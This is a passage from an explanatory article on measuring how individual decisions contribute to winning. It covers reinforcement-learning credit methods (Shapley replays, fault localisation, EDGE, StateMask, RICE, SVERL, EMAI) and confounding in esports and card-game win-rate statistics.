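The replay then reuses the recorded next state and reward if both the state and the action match the original. Otherwise, the simulator draws new ones. Suppose the agent captured and rolled a 5. A replay that captures again in the same position gets the same 5. A replay that guards instead gets new random events, and it can return to the recorded game only if it later reaches the same state as the original game at the same step.

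A game with 20 actions has more than a million possible sets, so Li and colleagues replay only a sample. They favour very small and very large sets, which have the largest weights in the formula, and use each replay to update the estimates for all the actions.

They set four requirements for a fair division of credit:

- **Causal admissibility:** an action that doesn't affect the result gets no credit.
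- **Causal power:** an action that does affect the result gets some credit, positive or negative.
- **Causal normality:** if two actions have the same effects, the one that improves on what the baseline would more probably have done gets more credit.
- **Causal effect scaling:** if the baselines are the same, an action with a larger effect gets more credit.

The paper proves that its Shapley values meet all four, but the argument for causal power does not account for the fact that positive and negative effects can cancel. Suppose an agent wins if it makes two matching moves. The agent always plays left and the baseline always plays right. Replacing one of the agent's moves with the baseline's loses the game, but replacing both still wins it. Each move therefore has an effect of +1 when we replace it first and −1 when we replace it second, so its Shapley value is zero even though it mattered.

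### The choice of baseline policy

The baseline can be a random player, a fixed reference policy or the agent's own policy, which Li and colleagues used in training. They show how much this choice matters in DoorKey, a small grid in which the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They used 4,096 replays to divide the credit for a perfect 13-step run.

Against a random baseline, nearly every step got the same credit, because one wrong step would usually have ruined the run. The credit dropped after the agent unlocked the door at step 8, since even a random player has some chance of reaching the goal from there. The second baseline was a navigator that heads straight for the goal and ignores walls. It would have made the same moves after the door was open, so those steps got almost no credit. The credit went equally to the key, the door and the moves in the first room that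 the navigator would not have made.

Picking up the key earned no immediate reward, but under both baselines it got about as much credit as unlocking the door. An explanation based on immediate rewards would have left out this move.

### The SkillLuck test

Li and colleagues' main test is a game called SkillLuck. The agent's first action selects either a skill branch, where its last action decides whether it wins, or a luck branch, where a fair coin decides. An agent that acts at random wins half its games on either branch, so choosing a branch has an advantage of zero.

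The researchers thought that the first action should get more credit on the skill branch than on the luck branch, and that the last action should get none on the luck branch. Of the methods they compared, only theirs satisfied both conditions. The ordinary advantage satisfied only the second.

We can calculate the credits for single games from the replay rule. The table leaves out the actions between the first and last, and assumes the coin toss happens as the agent enters the luck branch. The baseline is the agent's own random policy.

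| Recorded game | Credit for the first action | Credit for the last action |
|---|---|---|
| Skill branch, won | +0.125 | +0.375 |
| Luck branch, won | +0.25 | 0 |
| Luck branch, lost | −0.25 | 0 |

Averaged over coin tosses, choosing the luck branch earns zero credit and choosing the skill branch earns 0.125. But in a game won by a lucky toss, the first action earns 0.25, twice as much as in a game won by skill. The first action's credit is therefore free of luck only when averaged over many games, whereas the last action gets the right credit in every game.

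The researchers then tested whether their way of assigning credit helps agents learn. They added it to PPO, a standard training method, and compared the result with ordinary PPO and nine other methods. The games lasted 100 steps, and each method had 50 training runs at each level of random noise in the rewards. Without noise, several of the other methods matched or beat the new one. Li and colleagues attribute its slight shortfall to using only one replay per game. With noise of standard deviation 3, the new method succeeded more often than all the others, and ordinary PPO failed. It has an advantage here because the noise in the unchanged parts of a game is the same in the replay, so it cancels when we subtract one result from the other.

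In a second game, Combinatorial Lock, the agent earns 1 for making a series of correct moves, but at every step it can instead end the game for an immediate reward of about half as much. All the methods started with a record of one successful game. The new method, combined with a memory that favours games with influential actions, was the only one that still worked well with series longer than 10 moves. It learned from fewer games, but it needed 16 replays for each one, so it didn't reduce the total amount of simulation.

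All of these games are very small, and the method needs a simulator that can return to earlier states. Li and colleagues leave tests on Atari games and simulated robots to future work.

### Assumptions about hidden randomness

To say what would have happened after a different action, we have to assume something about the random events in the game. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, and a coin toss then decides the game. The buttons don't affect the odds. The agent presses red and wins.

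Two models fit any record of this game equally well, because each game reveals the result for only one button. In the first, the coin would have landed the same way whichever button the agent pressed. In the second, each button has its own toss.

Li and colleagues' replay rule follows the second model. Suppose the agent presses each button half the time and serves as its own baseline. After a win on red, it presses red again in half the replays and keeps the win. In the other half, it presses green, which triggers a new toss. It wins 75% of the replays, so pressing red gets a credit of +0.25. After a loss, the credit would be −0.25. Under the first model, the credit is zero in both cases. The method's first requirement, that a move with no effect gets no credit, therefore holds only within the assumed model, where pressing a different button can change how this particular toss lands.

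Li and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that it restricts only how we represent a game, not which games we can study. We can describe any game with separate random draws for each state and action without changing the probabilities or the best policy. This is a good answer for training, where credits of +0.25 and −0.25 average out. It doesn't help much in explaining a single game, because whether the button gets any credit depends on the representation we choose. They also list the exclusion of linked random events among the method's limitations.

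If a game's rules have the dealer shuffle the deck before play, the order of the cards is fixed from the start. A simulator can store that order as part of the starting state and replay the game with the same deck whatever the player does. But the rules don't determine how a die would have fallen if the player had thrown it after a different move.

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, address the same problem with a different assumption, noise monotonicity. They put the possible outcomes of each random event in order and assume that a higher hidden draw never leads to a lower outcome, whatever the agent does. A lucky draw for one action is then lucky for the others too. In the example of the two buttons, the coin would have landed the same way if the agent had pressed the other button, so the button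 gets no credit.

Triantafyllou and colleagues' assumption also fits any game, and observed play can't confirm it either. To check how much their results depended on the chosen order of outcomes, they repeated one experiment with five other random orders and reached similar conclusions. This check doesn't cover models that break the assumption, such as the one with separate tosses. For those models, they suggest reporting a range of possible effects instead of a single number.

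### Effects that pass through other players

A move can help because it improves the position or because of how other players respond to it. A bluff in poker, for example, works mainly through the opponent's response. Triantafyllou and colleagues show how to separate these two effects after the fact.

Their method compares three results. Y is the recorded result. Y_a is the average result if the agent had taken a different action, a, and everything else had followed from that. Y_R is the average result if the agent had kept its original action but all the players had later acted as they would have after a. The total effect of switching to a then splits into two parts:

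Y_a − Y = (Y_R − Y) + (Y_a − Y_R)

The first part, which the paper calls the total agent-specific effect, is the effect through the players' later actions, including the agent's own. The second part is the effect through the state of the game.

Their main example is a simulation in which a clinician and an AI system treat a patient with sepsis. The AI recommends a treatment in each round and the clinician can overrule it. In one failed case, treatment would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overruled the AI at step 10 and given drugs that raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation. The chance would have been 37.4% if the clinician had kept the original treatment at step 10 but the later decisions had been those that would have followed the drugs. So 37.4 percentage points of the effect came through later decisions and the remaining 44.6 through the patient's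 condition.

If the second part is measured by changing the action and keeping all later decisions as recorded, the two parts don't generally add up to the total, because a new response may work only in the new state. The two defences raised the same difficulty.

The Shapley value can further divide the effect through the players among them, by letting some respond to the new action while the others repeat their recorded actions. In the sepsis example, the AI's later responses account for about 26.5% of the total effect and the clinician's for about 19%. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician who couldn't have foreseen the AI's responses should therefore bear only 73.5% of the blame for the decision.

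They tested the division on 8,728 alternative actions from 600 failed treatments, all of which would have raised the probability of success by at least 80 percentage points. When they measured the clinician's and the AI's effects separately, the sum differed from the joint effect by as much as 95%, while the Shapley values always summed to the joint effect. The clinician's share fell as the simulated clinician trusted the AI more and, as it should, reached zero when the clinician never overruled the AI.

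A second experiment shows that a player can respond to a move without contributing to its effect. Two agents deliver coloured objects on a grid, following instructions from a language model. In the recorded game, both carried pink objects. The researchers made one agent pick up a green object instead, and the language model responded by sending it to a different destination. In one replay, this raised the total reward from 183.2 to 199.0. The language model got no credit for its response because it can't act on the grid, and the other agent got none because it didn't change its behaviour. All of the effect through the players came from the later moves of the agent that picked up the green object.

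The researchers then changed the language model's instruction instead of the agent's action. The total effect was the same, but all of it now passed through the agent's response. So two decisions can have equal effects on the result and still need different explanations.

### Measuring influence without rewards

All these measures need a result to divide. Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, look instead at how an action changes what other players are likely to do. One of their measures is the certainty of a player's policy:

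certainty = log(number of available actions) − entropy of the policy

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions. Certainty is zero if all the actions are equally likely and highest if the player is sure to choose one. An agent gets credit for how much its action increases its teammates' certainty, averaged over the orders in which the players' actions could take effect. A second measure gives credit for making the players' preferences more alike.

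In a foraging game, several agents must surround an apple to collect it. When one moved into place below the apple, the others became more certain where to go, and the expected reward rose for all of them. Over 500 games, actions that increased teammates' certainty generally also increased expected reward.

The link was weaker in other games. In a game of tag, when predators came close, the prey's expected reward fell but it became more certain, presumably because it had to flee. In one match of simulated football, just before a goal, teammates made the player with the ball more certain to shoot, while opponents made it less certain. But over 50 matches, neither had a noticeable average effect on the certainty or expected reward of the player with the ball. Selmonaj and colleagues therefore recommend using knowledge of the game to interpret the scores. A rise in certainty shows that a move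 influenced another player, but not whether it made winning more likely.

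## From single moves to a decision's contribution across all games

In the running example, the agent lowers its chance of winning by 15 percentage points when it captures instead of guarding. The effect on its overall win rate depends on how often it faces that position. If the position arises once in 20% of games and never in the others, always guarding there would raise the agent's win rate by 0.20 × 15 = 3 percentage points.

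A global measure of a decision must therefore include how often the situation arises and how the win rate changes if the agent decides differently every time. A local measure leaves out both, and including them can change which decisions look important. A move that adds 40 percentage points to the chance of winning, but is possible in only one game in 500, raises the win rate by 0.08 points. An improvement of half a point that the agent can make eight times a game raises it by 4 points.

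### The performance difference identity

The rule behind these calculations applies to any change of policy. Let π be the agent's old policy and π′ a new one, both playing against the same fixed opponent.

By Pan and Schölkopf's equation, the result of a game is the old policy's chance of winning at the start, plus the sum of the agent's advantages and the sum of the luck. Luck averages to zero, so over many games played with the new policy we get:

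win rate of π′ − win rate of π = average over games played with π′ of [A(s₀, a₀) + A(s₁, a₁) + …]

The advantages compare each action with the old policy, but the games are those of the new policy. If we group the terms by state, this becomes:

win rate of π′ − win rate of π = sum over all states s of N′(s) × [average of A(s, a) over the actions π′ chooses in s]

N′(s) is the average number of times per game that the agent reaches state s under the new policy. The equation is the performance difference identity, also called the policy improvement lemma. It holds for any two policies in a game that rewards only winning, without discounting. With other rewards, it gives the difference in expected return.

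In the running example, the two policies differ in only one state. The old policy always captures there, so its chance of winning from that state is 0.55 and guarding has an advantage of 0.15. The agent reaches the state 0.20 times per game, so the win rate rises by 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03.

The identity uses the number of visits under the new policy because a new decision can change how often a situation arises. Suppose guarding brings the same position back half the time. In games where the position arises, an agent that always guards would face it 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 times on average. The gain would be 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points. The old agent would face the position only once in each of these games, so an estimate based on its records would be 3 points.

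The size of a contribution also depends on which change to the agent's play we consider. In the earlier example, captures raise the chance of winning by 5 points in nine out of ten positions and lower it by 15 in the tenth, for an average gain of 3 points. If the agent has two chances to capture per game, regardless of how it plays, giving up all captures would lower its win rate by 2 × 3 = 6 points. Giving them up only in the bad positions would raise it by 2 × 0.1 × 15 = 3 points. Captures can therefore contribute a lot to an agent's win rate even though the agent captures too often.

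### Ranking decisions by replacing them

In a large game, nobody can calculate all these advantages and visits exactly. In *Ranking Policy Decisions*, Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) rank an agent's decisions using fault localisation, a technique that programmers use to find bugs. A programmer runs many tests, records which lines of code run in each, and suspects the lines that run mostly in failing tests. Pouget and colleagues apply this technique to the states in which an agent makes its decisions.

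The user first chooses what counts as a successful run, such as earning more than a certain reward, and a default action, such as repeating the previous action. The method then works as follows:

1. The agent plays many runs. When it first reaches a state in a run, a random draw determines whether it follows its policy there or takes the default action. It does the same if it returns to that state.
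2. The program marks each run as a pass or a fail.
3. For each state, it counts the passes and fails among runs in which the agent followed its policy there, and among runs in which it took the default action.
4. A formula converts the four counts into a score, and the program ranks the states by their scores.

The researchers use four formulas from software testing. One of them, Tarantula, finds code that runs mostly in failing tests. To find decisions that occur mostly in successful runs, we can swap passes and fails:

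score = p / (p + f)

Here p is the share of passing runs in which the agent followed its policy in that state, and f is the same share among failing runs. A score of ½ means the decision made no difference.

Suppose 1,000 runs reach the position in the running example, the default action is Guard, and the agent makes all its other decisions as usual. If the agent captures in 500 runs, it wins about 275 of them and loses 225. In the other 500 it guards, winning about 350 and losing 150. Then p = 275/625 = 0.44 and f = 225/375 = 0.60, so the score is 0.42. Since this is below ½, capturing makes a win less likely.

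The score would be the same if the position arose in 2% of games instead of 20%. Three of the four formulas leave out this frequency, so they mainly measure how much a decision matters once the position has arisen. To estimate the decision's contribution to the win rate, we would have to multiply the difference in pass rates by the share of games that reach the position.

To test the ranking, Pouget and colleagues built "pruned" policies, which follow the original policy only in the top-ranked states and take the default action everywhere else. They then measured how many states they had to restore to recover 90% of the original performance. The table gives some of the results, including those for CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart:

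| Game | States restored, using the ranking | States restored, in random order | Steps on which the pruned agent (using the ranking) followed the original policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 31% | 65% | 22% |
| Pong | 21% | 79% | 42% |
| Breakout | 10% | 100% | 54% |
| Space Invaders | 30% | 100% | 93% |
| Star Gunner | 40% | 100% | 99% |

The ranking clearly contains information about which decisions matter, but the last column shows that a small share of states can make up nearly all of play. In Star Gunner, the pruned agent took the default action on only 1% of steps, so the test provides little evidence about whether most of its routine decisions were necessary.

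Frequency alone isn't a good guide to which decisions matter either. When the researchers ranked states by how often the agent visited them, the pruned policies seemed to do well with few states, but only because they followed the original policy as often as possible. In CartPole, the most important decisions come when the pole is about to fall, but it is usually near the centre.

In 6 of the 23 Atari games, no pruned policy recovered 90% of the original performance. The researchers had reduced each screen to 18 × 14 coarse grey pixels so that similar screens would count as one state, but the runs still covered too few of the possible states. In Breakout, when they instead described each state by the positions of the ball and paddle, the pruned agent needed its original policy on 41% of steps, down from 54%.

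Another CartPole result supports the idea that small decisions can add up. A strong and a weak policy chose the same action in 80% of the top-ranked tenth of states. Most of their differences were in lower-ranked states.

McNamee and Chockler (2021), in *Causal policy ranking*, replaced the formulas with a direct estimate of a decision's effect:

effect = expected return with the chosen action − average expected return with a random action in its place

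The agent follows its policy at every other step. In twenty small mazes with lava to avoid, pruned policies based on this ranking did about as well as those based on fault localisation. In the earlier ranking, a random draw determines which runs use the default action, so the difference in pass rates at a given state reflects the effect of that decision, although McNamee and Chockler call the ranking non-causal because its formulas measure correlation. That effect is measured while some of the agent's other decisions are also replaced, whereas McNamee and Chockler change one decision at a time.

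### Predicting the result from recorded games

Another approach learns from finished games without changing any moves. Guo, Wu and colleagues, in *EDGE* (2021), train a model to predict an agent's final reward from the states and actions of a whole game. A neural network first summarises each time step. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then gives every step a number, f, that takes account of similar steps in the same game and in other games. The prediction is a weighted sum of these numbers:

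predicted final reward = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T

For games that end in a win or a loss, the model converts such sums into probabilities. The weights are the same for all games, so a large weight on step 40 indicates that the step is important across the agent's games. To explain a particular game, Guo and colleagues also include the steps that correlate closely with the important ones.

A weight for each step number makes sense if every match follows a similar course. But in a long strategy game, step 40 could be a battle in one match and a quiet turn in the next.

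A step can also predict the result without causing it. In a game of Pong that the agent lost, EDGE marked the last few steps, in which the agent missed the ball. Guo and colleagues take this to mean that the agent was out of position. The miss predicts the loss very well, but the decision that put the agent in the wrong place may have come earlier.

To check the results, the researchers therefore replayed a game up to the longest unbroken sequence of steps that EDGE had identified as important, made the agent act at random during those steps, and let it finish the game with its own policy. They did the same for several other explanation methods. Random actions at the steps EDGE chose changed the final reward most, after accounting for the length of the sequence.

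They also tried to correct the agent's mistakes by replaying each lost game ten times, with random actions at five consecutive important steps, and saving any actions that led to a win. The agent then used these actions whenever it met almost the same state again. Its win rate rose by 2.75 percentage points in Pong, by 2.91 in You-Shall-Not-Pass, where a runner tries to get past a blocker, and by 1.21 in Kick-And-Defend, where a kicker plays against a goalkeeper. Choosing the steps with other methods gave smaller gains, apart from one tie in Kick-And-Defend, and sometimes lowered the win rate.

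### Randomising the steps that don't matter

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, look for steps at which an agent could act at random without affecting its final reward. They train a second network, called a mask, that watches the game and decides at each step whether to replace the agent's action with a random different one. The training minimises this quantity:

|average total reward with the mask − average total reward without it|

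The difference would be zero if the mask never randomised the agent's actions, so the researchers require it to randomise at least a certain share of steps. A state's importance is then the probability that the mask does not randomise the agent's action in that state.

The training procedure approximates the performance difference identity by counting visits under the old mask instead of the new one. The approximation can be badly wrong after a large change, as in the example where guarding doubled the number of visits. The error is small if the mask changes only slightly, so the procedure limits how much the mask can change in one update.

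Across ten games, the mask changed the agent's average reward by a mean of 5.2% and a maximum of 15%, so small contributions could go undetected. For an agent that wins half its games, the 3 percentage points it could gain by guarding in the running example would be a 6% change.

In Pong, StateMask rated the steps in which the ball approached the agent's paddle as important and those in which it flew away as unimportant. In a game of Connect 4 that the agent won, it picked out the first move and the last two. Like Guo and colleagues, the researchers also ran a test that replaced the agent's actions at the most important steps with random ones. StateMask did better than EDGE and two methods based on value estimates, one of which uses the gap between the best action value and the average one. Cheng and colleagues suggest that value estimates are often too similar in neighbouring states to show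 which step matters.

They then retrained agents from the start of the most important sequence in each game, choosing the sequences with either EDGE or StateMask:

| Game | Change in win rate with EDGE (percentage points) | Change in win rate with StateMask (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | +1.13 | +1.87 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | +0.07 | +2.42 |
| Connect 4 | +2.00 | +2.40 |
| DouDizhu (a card game) | 0.00 | +0.47 |

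These gains show where retraining helped, but they don't measure how much the original decisions contributed to winning. They also depend on the repair method. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, EDGE led to a gain of only 0.07 points here, compared with 2.91 in Guo and colleagues' own experiment.

*RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) simplified the training. The new mask is trained to maximise the agent's reward plus a small bonus for each action it randomises. It was about as accurate as StateMask in the tests and took 16.8% less time to train. The simplification assumes that, in every state, a random action is on average no better than following the agent's policy.

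The running example breaks this assumption, because the only alternative to capturing is better. A mask trained as in RICE would replace Capture with Guard, because Guard earns the mask both more wins and the bonus. It would therefore rate the position as unimportant, although the agent makes a serious mistake there. StateMask penalises any change in reward, including an improvement, so it would tend to leave the capture alone and rate the position as important. The StateMask researchers tested a version that maximised reward instead, which gave less accurate explanations for poorly trained agents.

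To improve agents, RICE continues their training from a mixture of the important states and ordinary starting positions, with an extra reward for exploring. In four simulated movement tasks, this improved every agent, but starting from randomly chosen states achieved 86% to 94% of the gain. The choice of states mattered much more in a driving simulation, where the agent's score rose from 10.3 to 17.0 with the states RICE chose but only to 11.7 with random ones.

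An important state isn't always a good place to look for improvements. As the RICE paper notes, the agent may already have learned the best action there.

### What the agent sees and who is on the team

We can also measure how much a piece of information contributes across all games. The global measure in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (SVERL) uses Shapley values to do this, hiding features from the agent in every state. It assumes that an agent missing some features acts as it does on average in the states that match what it can still see, with more weight on the states it visits more often.

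In one small grid, the agent loses 1 point per move and gains 10 for reaching the goal. It should go east from one corner and north from every other cell it visits. In one of the cells where it should go north, knowing only the y coordinate makes the agent more likely to go east, so the y coordinate has a negative local value there. Its global value is still positive, at 0.64, compared with 1.43 for the x coordinate. Information can therefore help the agent overall even if it does harm in a particular state.

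The extended 2025 version, *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, develops a local measure that hides features only in the state it explains. In a tic-tac-toe game against a perfect opponent, the agent must block a line of two. The opponent's two marks get the most credit for the outcome, because the agent might not block if it couldn't see them. They get no credit for predicting the outcome, because the agent draws every game when it can see the whole board.

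In a team game, the contributor could be a player. *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025), by Chen, Wang and colleagues, extends the idea behind StateMask to teams with a method called EMAI. Each team member has its own mask, which either randomises that member's action or leaves it unchanged at each step. The masks are trained together to randomise as many actions as possible while keeping the team's reward the same. A member is important at a given step if its mask rarely randomises its action there.

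To test this, the researchers randomised the action of the member EMAI rated most important at each step. They divided the resulting change in reward by the change from randomising the action of a member picked at random. The ratio was above 1 in all seven tasks, ranging from 1.22 in a football exercise to 4.34 in a StarCraft battle. When they applied StateMask to each member separately, the ratio was lower in every task. In a battle of 27 units against 30, it was 0.74, so StateMask did worse than a random choice. EMAI scored 1.60 there and picked out the units on the flanks, which spread out to surround the enemy.

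Chen and colleagues then replaced some actions of the most important members with actions from high-scoring games. The average team reward rose in all seven tasks, but in two of them the gain was smaller than its standard deviation. EMAI scores each member at each step, so we would have to average the scores over many games to find a member's overall importance.

### Dependence on the substitute action

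All these contributions compare what the agent does with something else, and the choice of substitute can change the result:

| Method | Observes or intervenes | What replaces the agent's own choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fault localisation | Intervenes | A default action chosen by the user |
| Causal ranking | Intervenes | A random action |
| EDGE | Observes, then intervenes to check | Nothing when scoring; random actions in the check |
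| StateMask and RICE | Intervene | Random actions |
| Global SVERL | Intervenes by hiding information | The agent's average behaviour given what it can still see |
| EMAI | Intervenes | Random actions of individual team members |

Pouget and colleagues reran their experiments with a random action as the default instead of the previous action. The pruned policies did about as well or slightly worse, with a difference of 10% or less in most games. This shows that both defaults lead to useful rankings, but a particular state's rank could still change with the default. In CartPole, for instance, repeating the previous action treats the two sides alike, but if the default were always to push right, decisions would matter more when the pole leaned left than when it leaned right.

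Random actions cause the same problem as comparing a move with the average alternative. Researchers also test StateMask, RICE and EMAI with random actions, which favours these methods because they learn from the effects of such actions. Their good results show that they can predict the damage from random play, but not that they can find the decisions where a better move would help most.

For SVERL, the substitute is an assumption about how the agent would act with less information. The 2025 paper gives the example of a car at a junction with a sign showing the direction and distance to its destination. Seeing the sign raises the car's expected return from 4 to 9. If the car would choose at random whenever it couldn't see the direction, the direction gets all 5 points of credit. If the car could also work out the turn from the distance alone, each feature gets 2.5.

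### Decisions that depend on each other

In the earlier example of a moat and a wall, either defence alone adds 30 points to the chance of winning, and adding the other makes no further difference. McNamee and Chockler rank decisions by changing one at a time, so both defences get an effect of zero. They suggest that more advanced causal methods could detect combinations of decisions, but leave this to future work.

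Fault localisation can detect the defences because it sometimes removes both. If it replaces each decision with probability μ, the wall is missing in a share μ of runs, so removing the moat loses 30μ points on average. This is 15 points at μ = ½ but 3 at μ = 0.1. Pouget and colleagues chose this probability by hand for each environment, so a setting meant to produce useful runs can also affect the ranking.

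StateMask could randomise either defence but not both. The one it left alone would look important and the other would not, although the two are interchangeable. It can also miss decisions with opposite effects. If randomising one decision adds 5 points and randomising another subtracts 5, the mask can randomise both without changing the average reward. Cheng and colleagues list this among the limitations of StateMask. EMAI trains its masks together to account for cooperation, but it could have the same difficulty with two team members who can replace each other.

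If the agent builds both defences in every game, EDGE can't determine what they contribute, because the records contain no games without them. Global SVERL handles interactions between pieces of information by considering every combination of hidden features. This takes so much computation that the 2025 paper describes a version of Minesweeper with about 175,000 states as near the limit for exact calculation.

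The performance difference identity gives the correct total when several decisions change, but its terms depend on the order of play, as WPA does. If a new policy no longer builds either defence, the identity attributes the whole loss to the defence skipped last.

### Whether the final reward means winning

A contribution to the final reward is a contribution to winning only if the game gives no reward for anything else. EDGE comes closest to this in its main tests, where all three games have two players and give a reward only at the end. Guo and colleagues also report changes in win rate.

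Eight of the ten games used to test StateMask have a winner, including Connect 4, tic-tac-toe and StarCraft II. But the mask preserves discounted reward, so it may mark a step as important because random actions there would delay a win without making it less likely. The other two games, CartPole and another balancing task, have no winner, and neither do the four movement tasks in RICE, where a higher score means better movement.

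SVERL's results depend on the reward in each game. In tic-tac-toe, the agent gets −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and it can't win against a perfect opponent, so its expected return is the negative of its probability of losing. In the small grid, the return also depends on the number of steps. EMAI measures team reward, and its StarCraft battles give rewards throughout play, so a unit could be important for earning rewards without being important for winning.

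Most of Pouget and colleagues' Atari results concern points. They also stopped each run after 600 steps, so even in Pong a high score doesn't necessarily mean the agent would have won. But their method is easy to adapt, because the user decides what counts as a pass. If a run passes only when the agent wins, the difference in pass rates at a state estimates how much the agent's decision there changes its chance of winning, compared with the default action.

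## Estimating win contributions from recorded and simulated games

Many of these methods need a program that can replay a game with a different action, but analysts often have only records of finished games. It is easy to calculate from those records how often players won the games in which they made a certain kind of move, but that win rate can make a bad move look good.

### Why raw win rates mislead

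Suppose many players have faced the choice between Capture and Guard. In half of the recorded positions the game was even, and in the other half the player was already ahead:

| Position | Win rate after Capture | Win rate after Guard | Share of players who capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 55% | 70% | 20% |
| Ahead | 90% | 95% | 80% |
| All positions | 83% | 75% | 50% |

In 1,000 positions, players capture 500 times, 100 times when the game is even and 400 times when they are ahead. They win 55 + 360 = 415 of these games, or 83%. In the other 500 positions, 400 even and 100 ahead, they guard and win 280 + 95 = 375, or 75%. Capturing has the better overall record, although it lowers the chance of winning compared with guarding by 15 percentage points in even positions and by 5 when the player is ahead.

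Being ahead is a confounder, which means that it affects both the choice of move and the result. To remove its influence, we compare the moves within each kind of position and then average, giving both moves the same mix of positions:

adjusted win rate of a = sum over kinds of position of (share of all positions) × (win rate after a in that kind)

This gives 72.5% for Capture and 82.5% for Guard, so capturing lowers the win rate by 10 percentage points on average. The adjustment works only if the records contain every important confounder and players sometimes choose each move in each kind of position. The agent in the running example always captures, so Guard's effect can't be estimated from its own records.

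In League of Legends, a team battle game, players buy items to strengthen their characters. The post */dev*, by the game's developer Riot Games, reports that one item, Mejai's Soulstealer, often has a win rate of 80%. Players buy it only after building an early lead, so they are already likely to win. If Riot Games weakened the item until its win rate fell to 50%, buying it would lower a player's chance of winning. The company therefore planned to use win rates mainly for a class of items that players nearly always buy first, and to judge other major items by how often players buy them.

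The length of a game can distort win rates too. A Blizzard developer, in a comment reproduced under *An interesting effect of deck archetype on "Drawn Winrate" percentages*, recalls that almost every card in one slow-playing *Hearthstone* deck looked extremely powerful, although the deck won only about half its games. Players drew 20 to 25 cards in the games they won and 7 to 12 in those they lost. If we take the middle of each range, even a card with no effect would have a win rate of about 70% in the games where players drew it. Captures in a strategy game would likewise seem to help the agent win, even if they had no effect, if its wins lasted longer than its losses.

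Sometimes the game randomises part of the comparison. The site 17Lands collects records of Magic: The Gathering, a card game in which players pick cards one at a time and build a deck from them. A card can have a high win rate just because it tends to end up in good decks, so the site also compares games where a player drew the card with games where it stayed in the deck. Shuffling largely decides which happens, but Ramos (2026), in *Embarrassingly Causal*, points out that longer games give players more chances to draw the card. The comparison also measures the benefit of drawing a card, but a player choosing cards needs to know the benefit of picking it over another.

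Ramos still defends using the data, since nobody doubts that the choice of cards affects the result. This is a good reason to collect and study such records, but it doesn't show that a particular card's figure has the right size or even the right sign. The evidence that the figures work well in practice comes from the advice of expert players rather than from a test.

Skill is another confounder. *Removing Skill Bias from Gaming Statistics* (2018) gives a constructed example of 100 games in which players who got a favourable event won 60% of the time. All of those wins went to the two stronger players. One of them beat the weakest player in all 40 of their games, whichever of the two got the event. *Robust Player-Conditional Champion Ranking for League of Legends* (2026) names teammates, opponents, the order in which players choose characters and several other factors as further confounders,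 and warns against treating raw win totals as effects.

### Adjusting with a win-probability model

Nobody can sort positions by hand according to all these factors. Jalovaara (2024), in *Win probability estimation for strategic decision-making in esports*, instead trained a neural network to estimate the chance of winning from features such as gold, levels, kills and destroyed turrets. The thesis then measures the change in this estimate from the purchase of an item until the player loses or replaces it, or until the game ends. For a character called Shen, the four most popular first major items had these results:

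| Item | Win rate | Average chance of winning at purchase | Average win probability added | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic Hydra | 51.94% | 51.41% | +1.46 points | 2,189 |
| Heartsteel | 54.15% | 53.66% | +0.66 points | 1,411 |
| Sunfire Aegis | 49.10% | 50.53% | −0.51 points | 3,004 |
| Hollow Radiance | 51.25% | 52.76% | −0.84 points | 1,602 |

Heartsteel has the highest win rate, but players tend to buy it when they are ahead. After the adjustment, Titanic Hydra comes first, but it leads Heartsteel by only 0.8 points. With this many purchases, the standard error of the difference (its typical sampling error) is about 1.7 points. The lead also depends on the model's estimate at the end of the period. If we instead subtract the chance of winning at purchase from the actual win rate, the two items are practically tied, with gains of 0.53 and 0.49 points.

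The adjustment therefore explains most of Heartsteel's high win rate, but the data can't establish which of the two items is better. The better item may also depend on the opponent. Against opponents who deal magic damage, Heartsteel gained 2.24 points and Titanic Hydra lost 0.21, but these figures come from only 304 and 493 purchases.

### Calibration

A model used in this way has to be calibrated, which means that players win about 70% of the positions to which it gives a 70% chance. To check this, analysts sort positions into groups with similar forecasts and compare each group's average forecast with its actual share of wins. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps:

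ECE = sum over groups of (share of positions in the group) × |actual share of wins − average forecast|

Jalovaara trained the model on 350,000 matches and tested it on 50,000 others. Its calibration error, calculated with 20 groups, was 0.90 percentage points. This is good for forecasting, but the average effects of the four items were only 0.5 to 1.5 points, so errors of this size could change the items' order if the errors differed from item to item.

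Calibration is different from accuracy, the share of games in which the model favours the eventual winner. Jalovaara cites an earlier League of Legends model whose designers reduced its calibration error from 4.47 to 0.57 points, while its accuracy rose only from 73.0% to 73.8%. Jalovaara's own model was more accurate, at 75.9%, but slightly less well calibrated.

A well-calibrated model can still give useless estimates. The model mentioned earlier, which gives both sides a 50% chance until the game ends, is perfectly calibrated if the sides are equal. Calibration also doesn't remove confounding. In the invented records above, a model given only the player's move would forecast an 83% chance of winning after Capture and 75% after Guard. Both forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, but they would rank the moves in the wrong order. Analysts therefore need to check calibration separately for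 each kind of position they want to compare, such as even positions and positions in which the player is ahead.

### Positions from one game share one result

A recorded game may contain hundreds of positions but has only one result, so if a team wins on a lucky final play, every position from that game counts as a win in the data. Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2024), in *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability*, studied how much this matters in American football, where analysts had fitted models to 229,635 plays from 4,101 games.

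Nobody knows the true win probabilities in football, so the researchers invented a much simpler game. The ball moves one step left or right at random, reaching either end scores a point, and the game lasts 56 plays, with a coin toss to settle ties. They could calculate the exact chance of winning in every state and test how closely a standard machine-learning model estimated it from simulated records.

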